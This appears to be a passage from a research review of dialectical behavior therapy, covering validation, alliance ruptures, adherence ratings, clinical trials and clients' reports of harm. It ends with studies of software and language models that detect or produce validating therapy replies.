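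Earlier experiments reviewed in the same article found clearer harm from invalidation than benefit from validation. Shenk and Fruzzetti gave students feedback while they did stressful math problems. Invalidated students became more upset and their heart rates rose. Validated students' heart rates fell, but they didn't report feeling significantly better. Another experiment also included a neutral response. Invalidated people had faster heart rates than the others, but validated people didn't differ significantly from those who got the neutral response.

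Without a neutral condition, a researcher can't tell whether validation helped or invalidation hurt. Two studies of people describing pain have this problem. In the one on back pain, people who received validating responses reported less pain and frustration afterward, while those who received invalidating responses became more frustrated, so part of the difference between the groups came from the harm done by invalidation. The evidence so far is stronger that therapists should avoid invalidating clients than that one more validating remark will calm a client.

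Experiments can also use something closer to a real therapist's reply. In the 2026 study *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, researchers randomly assigned people to read one of two therapist responses after the same opening prompt. The validating response acknowledges the reader's pain and says that their reactions seem "neither exaggerated nor arbitrary." Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the reply. But everyone in that condition read the same reply, whether or not their reactions were exaggerated, so its claim would have been true for some readers and false for others. To test Linehan's kind of validation, researchers would have to check the replies against the facts of each case before randomizing among them.

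### Ruptures in the first weeks

Improving a client's mood by the end of a session matters only if it leads to later benefits, and some researchers have looked for links between what happens in sessions and how clients do afterward. Most of this work concerns alliance ruptures, which are strains or breakdowns in how client and therapist work together. Raters using the Rupture Resolution Rating Scale look for two kinds: withdrawal ruptures, in which the client pulls back from the therapist, for instance by going quiet or agreeing too readily, and confrontation ruptures, in which the client complains or attacks.

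In *Alliance rupture and resolution in dialectical behavior therapy for borderline personality disorder* (2018), Boritz, Barnhart and colleagues rated the early sessions of three clients who recovered over a year of DBT and three who didn't. The unrecovered clients had more withdrawal ruptures. Among the recovered clients, a better repair in one session made withdrawal less likely in the next. Among the others, withdrawal tended to continue however well the therapist seemed to have repaired the last rupture.

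This fits Linehan's rule that clients who withdraw need more validation than clients who fight. But six people are far too few to establish it, and the raters scored how well ruptures were repaired, not whether validation repaired them. Perhaps no early reply would have helped the clients who did not recover. *Rupture-Resolution Processes in Early Treatment for Borderline Personality Disorder* (Boritz, 2018) describes a planned follow-up with 12 clients from a larger trial of DBT, which would also test whether unresolved ruptures do the most harm when the therapist is less mindful.

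Elmadbak (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Defense Mechanisms and the Therapeutic Alliance*, used data from the same larger trial and found some support for the view that repair depends on the client. Raters scored the sixth session of 60 clients for ruptures and for defense mechanisms, which are automatic ways of protecting oneself from distress and range from mature ones like humor to immature ones like denial. Clients with less mature defenses had more prominent ruptures, specifically withdrawal ruptures. The strength of the link between prominent ruptures and poor repair, or worse symptoms at the end of treatment, also varied with the client's defenses. Elmadbak suggests that therapists may struggle to repair ruptures with clients who lack mature defenses, so the same skillful apology could work with one client and fail with another.

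Clients who rate the alliance as weak early in therapy can still improve. Burckell and McMain (2011), in *Contrasting Clients in Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Borderline Personality Disorder*, describe two clients who both rated it as weak in the first four sessions. One, a 42-year-old woman living in a boarding home, built a strong alliance over the year and improved on every measure. The other, a 25-year-old music graduate living with his parents, kept rating it low and improved little. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the alliance helped the woman improve or whether she came to like her therapist because she was improving.

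A warm relationship can go with more self-injury. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* reviews a comparison of DBT with treatment by community experts. DBT clients who saw their therapist as self-assured and protective reported less self-injury, while a stronger alliance was associated with more self-injury in the community treatment than in DBT. In *In-session Predictors of Self-Harm Behavior in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, Lynch (2019) suggests that DBT therapists' matter-of-fact tone makes them less likely to reward self-injury by accident. Linehan's contingency rule is based on the same reasoning.

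Lynch examined 98 recorded sessions with 21 clients, all treated by one therapist, for signs that a client would harm herself before the next session. The clearest sign was a mismatch between what a client said and the emotion she showed. Clients were more likely to injure themselves after sessions with more of this mismatch, even after Lynch accounted for how often they had done so before. The mismatch resembles apparent competence, and a therapist who listens at level 1 would notice it.

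Withdrawal and confrontation ruptures didn't predict suicide attempts. Lynch also sorted the sessions, which trained raters had watched on video, into five types by how often various warning signs appeared. Of the sessions before a suicide attempt, 70 percent belonged to the type with the fewest warning signs, though attempts were rare, so this figure rests on few cases.

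## Adherence ratings, treatment trials and clients' reports of harm

Counting a therapist's validating replies leaves out most of what the therapist does in a session, and a client whose mood improves after a session may still attempt suicide days later. To find out whether the whole treatment works as Linehan designed it, researchers rate complete sessions for adherence, meaning how closely they follow her manual, and compare the ratings with clients' outcomes.

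### How raters score a session

Linehan and Kathryn Korslund wrote the DBT Adherence Coding Scale in 2003. In *The Dialectical Behavior Therapy Adherence Coding Scale (DBT ACS)*, Harned, Korslund and colleagues (2021) tested how well it measures adherence. Trained observers rate a session on 66 items, which produce a global score from 1 to 5. Scores above 4.0 count as adherent, and lower scores suggest that the therapist needs supervision.

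The standard is hard to meet. In *Predicting dropout in outpatient dialectical behavior therapy*, three experienced coders rated randomly chosen tapes from a clinic whose therapists all had intensive training and supervision from Linehan or the team's leader. The therapists' scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 and averaged 4.0, so some fell short.

Researchers have to request the full scale, according to the University of Washington's *DBT Adherence Coding* page, which directs clinicians to a simpler measure. In *Dialectical Behavior Therapy Adherence Checklist for Individual Therapy (DBT AC-I) Training Manual*, Harned, Schmidt and Korslund (2021) describe a 26-item checklist that they derived from the full scale's 66 items. A rater considers the whole session, then scores each item 1 or 0. A total of 23 or more counts as adherent.

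Eleven items apply to every session, and two more apply once the client has committed to treatment. The other 13 depend on what happens in the session. A therapist who doesn't use one of these strategies still gets the point if the session didn't call for it. For example, he can earn the irreverence point without being irreverent if nobody was stuck. A point means that he did enough, whether or not he did it well.

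These are the items closest to the balance between acceptance and change:

| Item | When it applies | What earns the point | What loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation level 4 | When history or biology explains the response | Linking the response clearly to that cause | A vague link, such as "because you have borderline personality disorder" |
| Validation level 5 | Every session | Saying why the response makes sense now | Using level 4 where level 5 was possible |
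| Validation level 6 | Every session | Acting naturally and as an equal | An overly soothing voice, or treating the client as fragile |
| New behavior | Every session | Getting the client to do something differently in the room | Giving up as soon as she doesn't |
| Confrontation | When she makes light of a serious problem, or it must stop at once | Saying bluntly that it has to stop | A tentative or joking tone |
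| Irreverence | When she is stuck and other strategies aren't working | An unexpected remark that helps her get unstuck | Sarcasm or meanness |
| Balance | Every session | Leaning toward acceptance or change as the session requires | Pushing without enough validation, or switching chaotically |
| Dialectical thinking | Every session | Joining two opposed truths with "and" | Joining two statements that don't conflict |

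Raters distinguish replies that have nearly the same content. Telling a client that drunk driving will kill someone and has to stop counts as confrontation, but "If you keep driving while drunk, then you may hurt yourself" doesn't. Raters also mark a therapist down for telling a client that of course she is upset about her boyfriend leaving, given her history of rejection, when anyone would be devastated.

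The checklist leaves out the first three levels of validation, so raters can't use it to tell whether a therapist listened well or guessed accurately at an unspoken feeling. Its item on balance is also broader than Linehan's rule. She wanted balance within each interaction, but raters judge the session as a whole and pass one that leans heavily toward acceptance if, for example, the client is grieving for a friend. A therapist can therefore earn this point despite several badly judged replies.

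The item on new behavior shows how much the score depends on judgment. A rater would mark a therapist down for dropping a request at the first refusal, and participant 18's therapist did keep asking "what do you need?" But the manual's example of a serious effort also includes finding out what is getting in the client's way, and by participant 18's account the therapist only repeated the question.

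### Who can use the scale

Harned and colleagues tested the checklist on two consecutive sessions from each of 50 therapist-client pairs. Trained observers' totals agreed closely with an expert rater's (ICC = 0.93) and with scores on the full scale (r = 0.90). The cutoff of 23 passed 91.1 percent of the adherent sessions, but also about 20 percent of the nonadherent ones.

Therapists who rated themselves did much worse. They agreed with the observers on 84.2 percent of items, but agreement on total scores was close to zero (ICC = 0.09). Both figures can be true because most therapists earn most of the points. Suppose a therapist gives himself all 26 points after every session, and the observer gives him 22. They agree on 22 of 26 items, or about 85 percent. But his total never changes, so it doesn't show which of his sessions were better, and he would pass himself on a session that the observer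 would fail.

The manual therefore advises against using self-ratings to judge adherence, and it says that nobody has tested the checklist with supervisors or colleagues who lack training on the full scale. The need for trained observers also helps explain why little is known about how closely ordinary clinics adhere to DBT, as *Therapist Adherence to Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Routine Practice* (2024) reports. Software ratings would be cheaper, if software could be trained to do them.

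### Whether adherence helps clients

The largest body of evidence comes from six clinical trials, in which trained observers rated the adherence of 83 therapists during 1,262 sessions with 288 patients. Researchers tested whether adherence predicted patients' later outcomes and whether patients' condition predicted later adherence.

Patients whose therapists were more adherent later made fewer suicide attempts and were less likely to drop out. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.32 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The link with dropout was strongest for patients also dependent on opioids. Adherence predicted fewer hospital admissions among patients of community therapists, and in trials that weren't limited to suicidal or self-injuring people.

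In the other direction, patients who injured themselves more often or functioned worse had more adherent therapists afterward. This is evidence against the objection that the main result arose because easier clients made their therapists look more adherent. If therapists do better work with sicker patients, that would hide some of the benefit of adherence, as in the invented clinic where level 4 validation seemed to make people feel worse. The main result could still reflect something else about the therapists, since those who follow a manual carefully may also be more experienced or have better support.

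Even if adherence prevents suicide attempts, the balance between acceptance and change may not be the reason. The total score also includes reviewing the diary card, doing a chain analysis and following a protocol after any self-injury. In that protocol, the therapist works out what led to the self-injury, plans for next time, asks for a commitment and looks for obstacles. These steps could prevent attempts even if the therapist's timing of validation made no difference. To attribute the effect to the balance, researchers would have to compare therapists who scored equally well on the other items but differently on the balance item.

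A meta-analysis of 83 studies gives weaker support for adherence. In *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self-Directed Violence and Suicidality*, Maxwell, Holland and colleagues (2026) found that studies reporting adherence had larger reductions in the use of crisis services, but only among studies without a comparison group. Maxwell and colleagues recorded whether a study had assessed adherence, not how high it was. Teams that check adherence are probably careful in other ways too, which could explain the larger reductions.

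They also found no difference in results between ordinary clinics and research settings. If adherence mattered a great deal, research settings might have done better, since researchers usually supervise therapists more closely. But the results varied so much between studies that a moderate difference could have been hard to see.

### Twelve women who received validation without pressure

The closest test of validation without pressure to change is the 2002 trial of heroin-dependent women with borderline personality disorder, *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12 step*. Linehan and her colleagues randomly assigned 11 women to a year of DBT and 12 to a treatment that used DBT's main acceptance strategies. Psychiatric Times describes the comparison treatment's individual sessions as based purely on acceptance, without direct emphasis on changing behavior.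 The researchers tested the women's urine three times a week.

| | DBT | Validation plus 12-step |
|---|---|---|
| Women who started | 11 | 12 |
| Stayed the full year | 64% (7 women) | 100% |
| Opiate use in the last four months of treatment | Stayed down | Rose significantly |
| Urine tests positive for opiates at 16 months | 27% | 33% |
| Overall psychiatric symptoms | Fell | Fell |

All four women who left were in the DBT group. If the treatment had made no difference to who left, the chance of this would have been about 4 in 100, and the chance of all four coming from the same group, whichever it was, about 9 in 100. The difference in retention is suggestive, but the evidence would have been much weaker if even one woman had left the validation group.

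The result supports one half of Linehan's account of her early failures and goes against the other. Pressure to change may well drive clients away, as she found. But Dimeff and Linehan (2008) write in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Abusers* that patients whom therapists encouraged only to accept their distress became enraged or hopeless, and in this trial every woman treated that way stayed for a year. The substitute medication that both groups received may have given them a reason to keep coming. Their 12-step programs may also have pushed them to change, because such programs ask members to give up drugs altogether.

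The DBT therapists also pushed for abstinence, combining the two halves of the treatment. Dimeff and Linehan describe a therapist who, in the first session, asks the client to promise to stop using drugs at once for as long as she is certain she can manage, whether that is a month or five minutes. She renews the promise when the time is up. If she uses drugs anyway, the therapist stops insisting and helps her work out what led to the lapse, limit the damage and make up for any harm to other people. Then he insists on abstinence again. He doesn't withhold medication or sessions because of a lapse, since that would punish her for the problem that brought her to treatment.

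This approach may explain why the DBT group kept their opiate use down until the end of the year, but so could the skills classes, which the validation group didn't get. The trial compared two treatment packages, so it can't show which part made the difference. By 16 months, the groups were only six percentage points apart.

The women in DBT also reported their drug use more accurately than the women in the validation group. Clients' own reports would therefore have been a more misleading measure of the validation treatment. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but perhaps some women in the validation group didn't want to disappoint a therapist who had only been kind to them.

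### What else could explain why DBT works

If DBT's skills classes do most of the work, a therapist's movement between validation and pressure may matter less than Linehan thought. Linehan, Korslund and colleagues, in *Dialectical behavior therapy for high suicide risk*, a trial published in 2015, took the treatment apart to see. They assigned 99 women to one of three treatments for a year, then followed them for another year:

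- standard DBT, with both individual therapy and skills training
- skills training plus a case manager, with no individual DBT therapist
- individual DBT therapy plus an activities group that taught no skills

Maxwell and colleagues cite the trial as evidence both that parts of DBT can work on their own and that the full program works better. The first finding is hard to explain if the benefit comes from balancing validation and pressure to change in individual sessions, since some of these women had no individual DBT sessions. The balance could still matter, because skills classes teach people to tolerate distress as well as to change, and a good case manager may validate clients without calling it that.

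Other evidence points to the skills themselves. Barnicot, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016), in *Skills use and common treatment processes in dialectical behaviour therapy*, summarize a 2010 study in which clients in DBT were using its skills three times as much by the end of treatment as clients in other therapies. The researchers divided the benefit of DBT into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of DBT on skills use × effect of skills use on outcome)

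If the direct effect falls to about zero, skills use statistically accounts for all of the benefit. This happened for suicide attempts, depression and anger. Skills use accounted for only part of the drop in self-harm.

Barnicot and colleagues then followed 70 people in DBT at a British clinic, interviewing them every two months. Participants recorded how many days in the past week they had used each of the four kinds of skill, which gave a score from 0 to 28. Those who used the skills more were less likely to drop out over the next two months and harmed themselves less during that time. Neither the alliance with the therapist nor the client's faith in the treatment was independently related to either outcome.

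This doesn't show that skills cause the improvement. People who feel better may find it easier to practice, and Barnicot and colleagues say the direction of the link with self-harm needs more study. Only 38 of the 70 were still in treatment after a year. Wibbelink, Sinnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Properties of the Dutch Version*, still call skills use a hypothesized mechanism. Lee, Harms and Jeffery (2022), in *The contribution of skills to the effectiveness of dialectical behavioral therapy*, found that over six months the skill of regulating emotions was important for good results, regardless of how clinics delivered the treatment.

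Validation and skills may also work together. A client who feels her therapist understands her may stay long enough to learn the skills and be willing to try them in a crisis. Researchers who watched videos of DBT with drug users concluded that opioid use fell through exchanges between therapist and client in which trust and safety mattered most, not through skills use in isolation. If they are right, a measure of skills use alone would not show how clients came to use the skills.

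Comparisons with other treatments raise a different doubt. In 2009, Shelley McMain and colleagues reported a Canadian trial comparing a year of DBT with general psychiatric management, which combines case management, talking therapy and medication. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. Barnicot and colleagues likewise say that three specialized therapies based on quite different theories achieve results comparable to DBT's.

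DBT's rules for moving between acceptance and change therefore can't be the only way to get these results. But a good psychiatrist may also take a patient's suffering seriously and expect her to do something about it, without having learned rules for this. If so, balancing acceptance and change could be necessary even though Linehan's instructions are not.

### Clients who say the treatment harmed them

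Average results can hide clients who got worse. Lawson and Farquharson interviewed seven staff members who had seen negative effects of DBT. They also interviewed the woman whose crying was counted by staff as therapy-interfering.

Several clients described therapists who followed the manual like a script and treated any objection as a symptom. Some said staff had forbidden them to talk about past trauma. Sophie had to wait 24 hours after harming herself before she could contact the team. She felt rejected and said this escalated her self-injury, which the rule is meant to reduce. Bea said the treatment mimicked the invalidation of her childhood, and Amanda became afraid to raise any concerns.

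The staff confirmed parts of this. Ayah had seen colleagues use irreverence and other provocative techniques very effectively, and had also seen the same techniques do harm "in certain hands." Claire thought that a therapy meant to move people away from black-and-white thinking often struggled with shades of gray itself. But the staff said much more than the clients did about insufficient funding and poor training. The relationship between therapist and client was a main theme of the clients' interviews but not of the staff's.

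Lawson and Farquharson recommend that therapists stop using irreverence and the deliberate withdrawal of warmth altogether. Defenders of DBT can fairly reply that much of what these clients describe is bad DBT by the treatment's own standards. Therapists lose points on the adherence checklist for mean-spirited irreverence, for punishment that is too harsh, and for solutions or homework that don't suit the client. Paul, a staff member, said that Linehan never meant the protocol to be universal. Some teams also weren't providing the full treatment; Nadia, for example, couldn't offer phone coaching because her employer hadn't given her a phone.

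This reply answers the complaints about scripts and sarcasm better than the complaints about punishment. Under the checklist, a therapist may withdraw warmth "in a clear and noticeable way" when he can't control what rewards a harmful behavior and there is no better behavior to encourage. He could earn a point for this even if his coldness reminded a client like Bea of her parents. Raters score mainly what the therapist does. They are supposed to consider the client's reaction when judging reinforcement, because warmth doesn't reward a client who doesn't value it, but the checklist has no similar test for whether a client experienced a penalty as abuse.

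The interviews also don't establish whether the clients received adherent DBT, as Lawson and Farquharson acknowledge. Defenders can answer that a harmful session wasn't real DBT, and nobody can check this without ratings of the sessions. A useful study would rate sessions for adherence, ask the same clients about harm, and test whether reports of harm are more common where adherence scores are low.

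The sample also included only eight clients, seven of them women and seven white British, and most participants had answered online advertisements. One researcher, who had received DBT and filled in for a DBT facilitator, did all the interviews. The interviews can't show how common such harm is, but Lawson and Farquharson cite estimates that 5 to 10 percent of clients experience negative effects across psychological therapies.

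### Noticing when a client is off track

Therapists who rely on their own judgment are very poor at recognizing when therapy is harming a client, according to research that Lawson and Farquharson review, and clients rarely bring it up. Amanda's silence could easily have looked like progress to her therapist. DBT's safeguards are the diary card and the consultation team, which knows mostly what the therapist reports.

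Therapists already use the diary card as a simple check for suicide risk. Under the adherence checklist, the therapist must follow the protocol for suicidal behavior if the client has harmed herself since the last session, or if her urges to harm herself have risen by at least three points on the card's five-point scale. A smaller rise can be enough if it is unusual for her, such as a 2 after months of zeros.

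Progress questionnaires extend this idea to clients who are getting worse more slowly. The client fills in a short symptom questionnaire before each session, and the therapist compares her score with the usual course for people who started out like her:

warning if (her score − expected score) > a margin set in advance

Suppose a client begins with a distress score of 80, and similar clients average 70 by the eighth week. If the alarm is set 10 points above that average, a score of 78 that week would not trigger it. A score of 84 would, and the therapist should then review the treatment with her and bring the case to his team.

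DBT clients are hard to track this way because their moods change so much, and because a client who has just started opening her mail may have a good reason to score worse for two weeks. Clinicians could wait for several high scores in a row, but they would then respond later to a client in real trouble. They could also track skills use with a questionnaire like the one Barnicot and colleagues used, since a drop in skills use may predict dropout up to two months ahead. Either method could miss a sudden crisis. In Lynch's recordings, most of the sessions before a suicide attempt showed few warning signs.

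Symptom scores also can't show whether a client is afraid of her therapist. The 32-item Negative Effects Questionnaire asks clients about harm directly, and the Experiences of Therapy Questionnaire focuses on what went wrong in the therapy itself. Lawson and Farquharson recommend regular reviews in which the therapist invites complaints, along with a way to complain anonymously. Anonymity matters most for clients like Amanda, who was afraid of her therapist and would otherwise have had to tell the therapist so.

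## Software that detects or produces validation and change moves

Trained observers can rate only a small share of therapy sessions, and therapists are poor judges of their own adherence. Software could analyze every session, including those of an AI therapist that talks to thousands of people at once. Most of the programs described here come from research on everyday conversation, CBT and motivational interviewing (a counseling method that draws out a client's own reasons for changing), and their categories only partly match Linehan's.

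### Recognizing a validating reply

In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) split emotional validation into three tasks for a dialogue program: recognizing a validating reply, deciding when to give one, and writing one. They cite Linehan and describe validation as acknowledging that a person's feelings make sense, but they classify replies only as validating or non-validating and don't use her six levels of validation.

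The researchers drew mainly on two collections of English conversations and added Japanese versions of them. In the larger collection, crowdworkers described emotional situations to a listener. In the other, trained volunteers comforted people about real problems. Annotators labeled about 5,800 replies. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to label the remaining 94 percent.

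They scored their programs with three related measures:

precision = validating replies flagged / all replies flagged

recall = validating replies flagged / all validating replies

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for validating and non-validating replies, so a program can't score well by calling every reply validating.

Three native speakers of each language then judged 100 automatically labeled replies and agreed with the classifier 85 percent of the time. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On these replies the classifier's macro-F1 was 82 out of 100 and the judges' own was 85, so by this standard the classifier recognizes validating language nearly as well as people do.

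But the classifier reads only the reply, not the message it answers, so it can't check whether the reply is true of the person. It would probably also miss functional validation.

### Deciding when validation is due

In the timing task, a program reads the conversation up to the person's latest message and decides whether the next reply should validate. Apparently, a message was labeled as a moment for validation if the listener's actual reply to it counted as validating. The program therefore learns when crowdworkers and volunteers validated, which may not be when a therapist should.

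Pang and colleagues built a detector called MEGUMI for this task. It combines a general model of what a message means with models trained to recognize emotion in English and Japanese text:

combined signal = h × meaning + (1 − h) × emotion

For each message, the program sets a number h, between 0 and 1, that controls how much the emotional tone counts.

To check the labels, the researchers took 200 messages, half of them labeled as moments for validation, and asked three native speakers of each language whether a validating reply should follow. The judges matched the labels 72 percent of the time, and their kappa with each other was only 0.45. The precision and recall figures also show roughly how many of the 200 messages each judge or program flagged:

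| | Messages flagged, of 200 | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 134 | 66 | 89 | 71 |
| MEGUMI | 81 | 64 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, given three examples | 166 | 53 | 88 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given no examples | 193 | 50 | 97 | 37 |

The two language models at the bottom selected validation for almost every message. Llama's precision is the same as a coin toss would give, since half of the messages had the label. Both models are small and well behind the best of 2026, so stronger models may not do this.

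MEGUMI had the best macro-F1 of any program, but it made the opposite mistake, flagging far fewer messages than the judges did. The researchers wanted high precision because frequent hollow acknowledgments make a listener seem insincere. That is reasonable for small talk but riskier in DBT, where a client who is nearly overwhelmed needs validation at once, and missing that moment may do more harm than one unnecessary sympathetic remark.

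The judges' answers also cast doubt on the labels. They wanted validation after about 45 of the 100 messages that the actual listeners hadn't validated, so people might have welcomed some of the validation that counts as excessive when a program gives it.

Most of Linehan's timing rules depend on information that this kind of data doesn't contain. The English conversations in the larger collection average about four turns, so a program can't learn from them that a client needs more validation in her second session than in her fortieth, or that comforting her after self-injury might reward the self-injury.

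### Writing the reply

GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.1 8B were better at writing validating replies than at timing them. Native speakers rated 100 replies for how validating they seemed. Human replies averaged 5.71, GPT-4.1 Nano's 5.47 and Llama's 5.33. Scores for emotional understanding were slightly further apart, at 5.92, 5.59 and 5.35. The raters agreed only modestly, so differences this small mean little.

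In one example, someone says they would be afraid of getting trampled. The human listener replies, "Me too, that would be terrible." GPT-4.1 Nano replies that this makes sense and that it's understandable to feel worried. Both replies count as validating, but the human listener confirms that the danger is real, as a level 5 reply should. The model's reply gives no reason why the fear is understandable, so it would fit almost any worry.

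Pang and colleagues also had a language model grade the replies. Averaged over both languages, it gave every system a perfect 7.00 for safety and boundaries, so that item couldn't be used to rank the systems.

The researchers then tested both skills together on the 200 messages. The macro-F1 for the final behavior was 61 when MEGUMI decided whether to validate and GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the reply, compared with 50 to 55, depending on the setup, when GPT-4.1 Nano did both.

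### Which moves language models make by default

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier with more categories to study how models behave when asked to act as therapists. The classifier sorts therapist talk into 13 moves: six kinds of reflection, three kinds of question, problem solving, planning, normalizing, and teaching clients about psychology. It was a GPT model given definitions and examples, and its macro-F1 was 57.7, against 14.1 for random guessing.

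The researchers ran it on 259 motivational interviewing conversations that other researchers had sorted by quality. Therapists in the better conversations reflected on emotions more often, and about five turns earlier. Their share of problem solving was 9.2 percentage points lower. They also normalized less, which is another reason not to treat "anyone would feel that way" as a sign of good validation.

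The researchers then had four models, including GPT-4, take the therapist's place. All four offered problem solving more often than the average human therapist, GPT-4 by 31.9 points. But they also reflected on clients' needs and strengths more than the weaker human therapists did. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the models offered problem solving so often because developers had trained them to help people with tasks.

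A DBT therapist would object to a model offering solutions without first analyzing the problem or validating the client, but not to problem solving itself. The classifier can detect some of this because it records the order of moves as well as their number.

Two years later, *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) described the opposite tendency. According to the paper, models fall back on validation and reflection whatever the client needs, even when they answer exam questions about CBT well. Four models scored between 75 and 96 percent on such questions. The highest scorer, DeepSeek-R1-8B, got the lowest human ratings for applying CBT, and raters classed two-thirds of its replies as validation.

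For their main test, the researchers gave three other models 14 cases based on CBT role-plays. Another model played each client for ten turns. A program first broke down what the client said into triggers, thoughts, emotions and behaviors, and matched it to clinical terms. The therapist model then wrote three replies: one that validated the client, one that used Socratic questioning (questions that help a client examine a belief), and one that offered an alternative perspective. It chose the one it scored highest.

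| Model | Chose validation | Chose Socratic questioning | Chose an alternative perspective | Experts kept its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 36 | 14 | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30 | 109 | 1 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 115 | 25 | 0 | 48% |

Gemma 3 asked questions in most of its turns, so these counts, out of 140 turns per model, don't support the claim that every model leans toward validation. All three models rarely offered another way of seeing the situation, doing so in only 15 of 420 turns combined. Of the three moves, offering another view is the closest to DBT's cognitive modification.

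The menu may also explain part of the disagreement with the 2024 result. It has no category for advice, so a model's tendency to give advice has to appear as some other habit. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.3 without CBT guidance quickly offered to break the problem down with the user.

### How much the instructions changed

Sinha and colleagues invented a measure called Protocol Leverage Force to find out how far their guidance moved a model from its usual behavior. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together:

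F = w × Δ² / (d + ε)

Here w is the weight of the chosen strategy, and Δ is how much closer the guided reply is to the client's message than the model's ordinary reply would have been. The distance from the guided reply to the center of the model's ordinary replies is d, and ε is how much that center moves when someone rewords the ordinary instructions.

Average scores were 1.26 percent for Mistral, 1.18 for Gemma 3 and 1.34 for GPT-OSS. The researchers conclude that guidance nudges the models but can't overcome their habits. The percentages sound tiny, but they aren't shares of anything. Suppose that w is 1, the guided reply is 0.10 closer to the client's message, d is 0.50 and ε is 0.05. Then

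F = 0.10² / 0.55 = 1.8 percent

and a reply that moved twice as far would score about 7 percent. A score near 1 percent is thus compatible with a noticeable change in what the model says.

Squaring Δ also gives equal credit for moving toward or away from the client's words. Validation tended to bring replies closer to what the client had said, while Socratic questioning tended to take them further away. The formula doesn't measure whether either was good for the client, as the researchers acknowledge.

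Another of their measures estimates how closely a therapist's language follows the client's:

score = average distance from each therapist reply to the nearer of two client messages / average distance between all turns

Lower scores mean closer language, so a therapist who just repeated clients' words would score very low. The models scored between 0.18 and 0.23 and real CBT role-plays scored 0.28, so the models matched their clients' language more closely than human therapists did. For every model, validation gave the lowest score.

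The researchers also found that clients' language became more positive over time in both the human and the simulated sessions. It became calmer in the human sessions but more agitated in the simulated ones. The human sessions ran to about 60 turns, so the ten-turn simulated ones may have ended before the clients had time to calm down.

Eight reviewers with relevant training read three transcripts each and said whether they would keep the model's chosen reply, take one of the other two, or reject them all. They agreed little more than would be expected by chance (kappa 0.02 to 0.12). They also rated how strongly each strategy appeared. They were most confident about validation for two of the three models, but agreed less about it than about questioning for all three. Carson-Wong's raters agreed much more when using Linehan's six levels of validation, so precise definitions may help, although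 the two studies measured agreement differently.

Language models agreed with each other far more. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on whether a reply was appropriate for 87 to 99 percent of replies. The judgment could be easy, or the two models could have similar preferences. By GPT-5.1's ratings, the full guidance raised Gemma 3's share of appropriate replies from 59 to 66 percent, which is easier to interpret than the leverage score.

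### A virtual coach that validates, pushes or does both

Unlike these experiments, *Application of three different coaching strategies through a virtual coach* (Dol, Bode and colleagues, 2021) asked women who eat in response to distress which moves they wanted. The online study recruited participants through dieticians and randomly assigned them to short stories about a fictional woman. In one, Anita craves food after a bad experience. In the other, Lisanne has already lost control and feels ashamed. A virtual coach answers with validation, a focus on change, or a combination of the two based on DBT.

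Most participants preferred the combination. Those who saw only validation after Lisanne's episode often found it kind but unhelpful for preventing the next one. Some wanted a coach who was friendly but would "put it bluntly," which was the closest the study came to irreverence.

The participants firmly rejected one kind of validation. When the coach confirmed that eating is soothing, they said that the coach was justifying the behavior and that food could never comfort anyone. In Linehan's terms the coach had a point, since eating may briefly reduce distress, as self-injury does. But it had validated the part of Lisanne's behavior that she most regretted, as a therapist would by telling the client who cried in front of her boss that anyone would have cried.

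The coach's validation of Anita had a different problem. The coach complimented her for leaving the cookies in the jar, which participants enjoyed, but a compliment is praise rather than validation in Linehan's sense. The study therefore can't show how well Linehan's kind of validation works when someone is craving food.

The study is also weak evidence about which reply helps. The researchers sorted written comments into themes but didn't count how many women preferred each reply. The number of participants is 71 in the abstract but 76 in the main text. The women saw about two stories each on average, so few could have compared all three replies to the same situation. They were also commenting on a fictional person's conversation, and the researchers didn't measure what they ate afterward.

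### A DBT chatbot tested on students

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, let people use a program for a month. They randomly assigned 45 university students to three versions of a course in DBT's mindfulness skills:

- a website with text and videos
- the same material plus a general-purpose chatbot
- the same material plus a chatbot with DBT instructions, a library of DBT texts to draw on, practice scenarios, feedback and progress rewards

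The researchers excluded anyone with moderately severe depression or suicidal thoughts. They asked the students to practice for about ten minutes at least four times a week, and 42 finished.

The three groups didn't differ significantly in mindfulness, difficulty regulating emotions, or mood before and after practice. Students reported less difficulty regulating their emotions at the end of the month, but the whole sample improved, so this isn't evidence for the DBT chatbot. With 13 to 15 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit.

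One comparison did favor the DBT chatbot. A program scored how positive students' messages were:

score = 0 × P(negative) + 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

Between the first and last messages of a session, the average score rose by 4.28 points with the DBT chatbot and by 1.59 with the general one (p = 0.02). The program's scores agreed well with those of two human raters, so it was probably scoring the wording correctly. But a student who begins with "I can't cope with this exam" and finishes by describing a breathing exercise could gain nearly 5 points just by moving from a negative message to a neutral one. Students' own mood ratings, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.61 points with the DBT chatbot and 0.14 with the general one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

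Students with the DBT chatbot also met the weekly practice target more often, in 71 percent of weeks, compared with 53 percent for the website and 42 percent for the general chatbot. The progress rewards may have caused this, since two students in the DBT chatbot group said the rewards motivated them.

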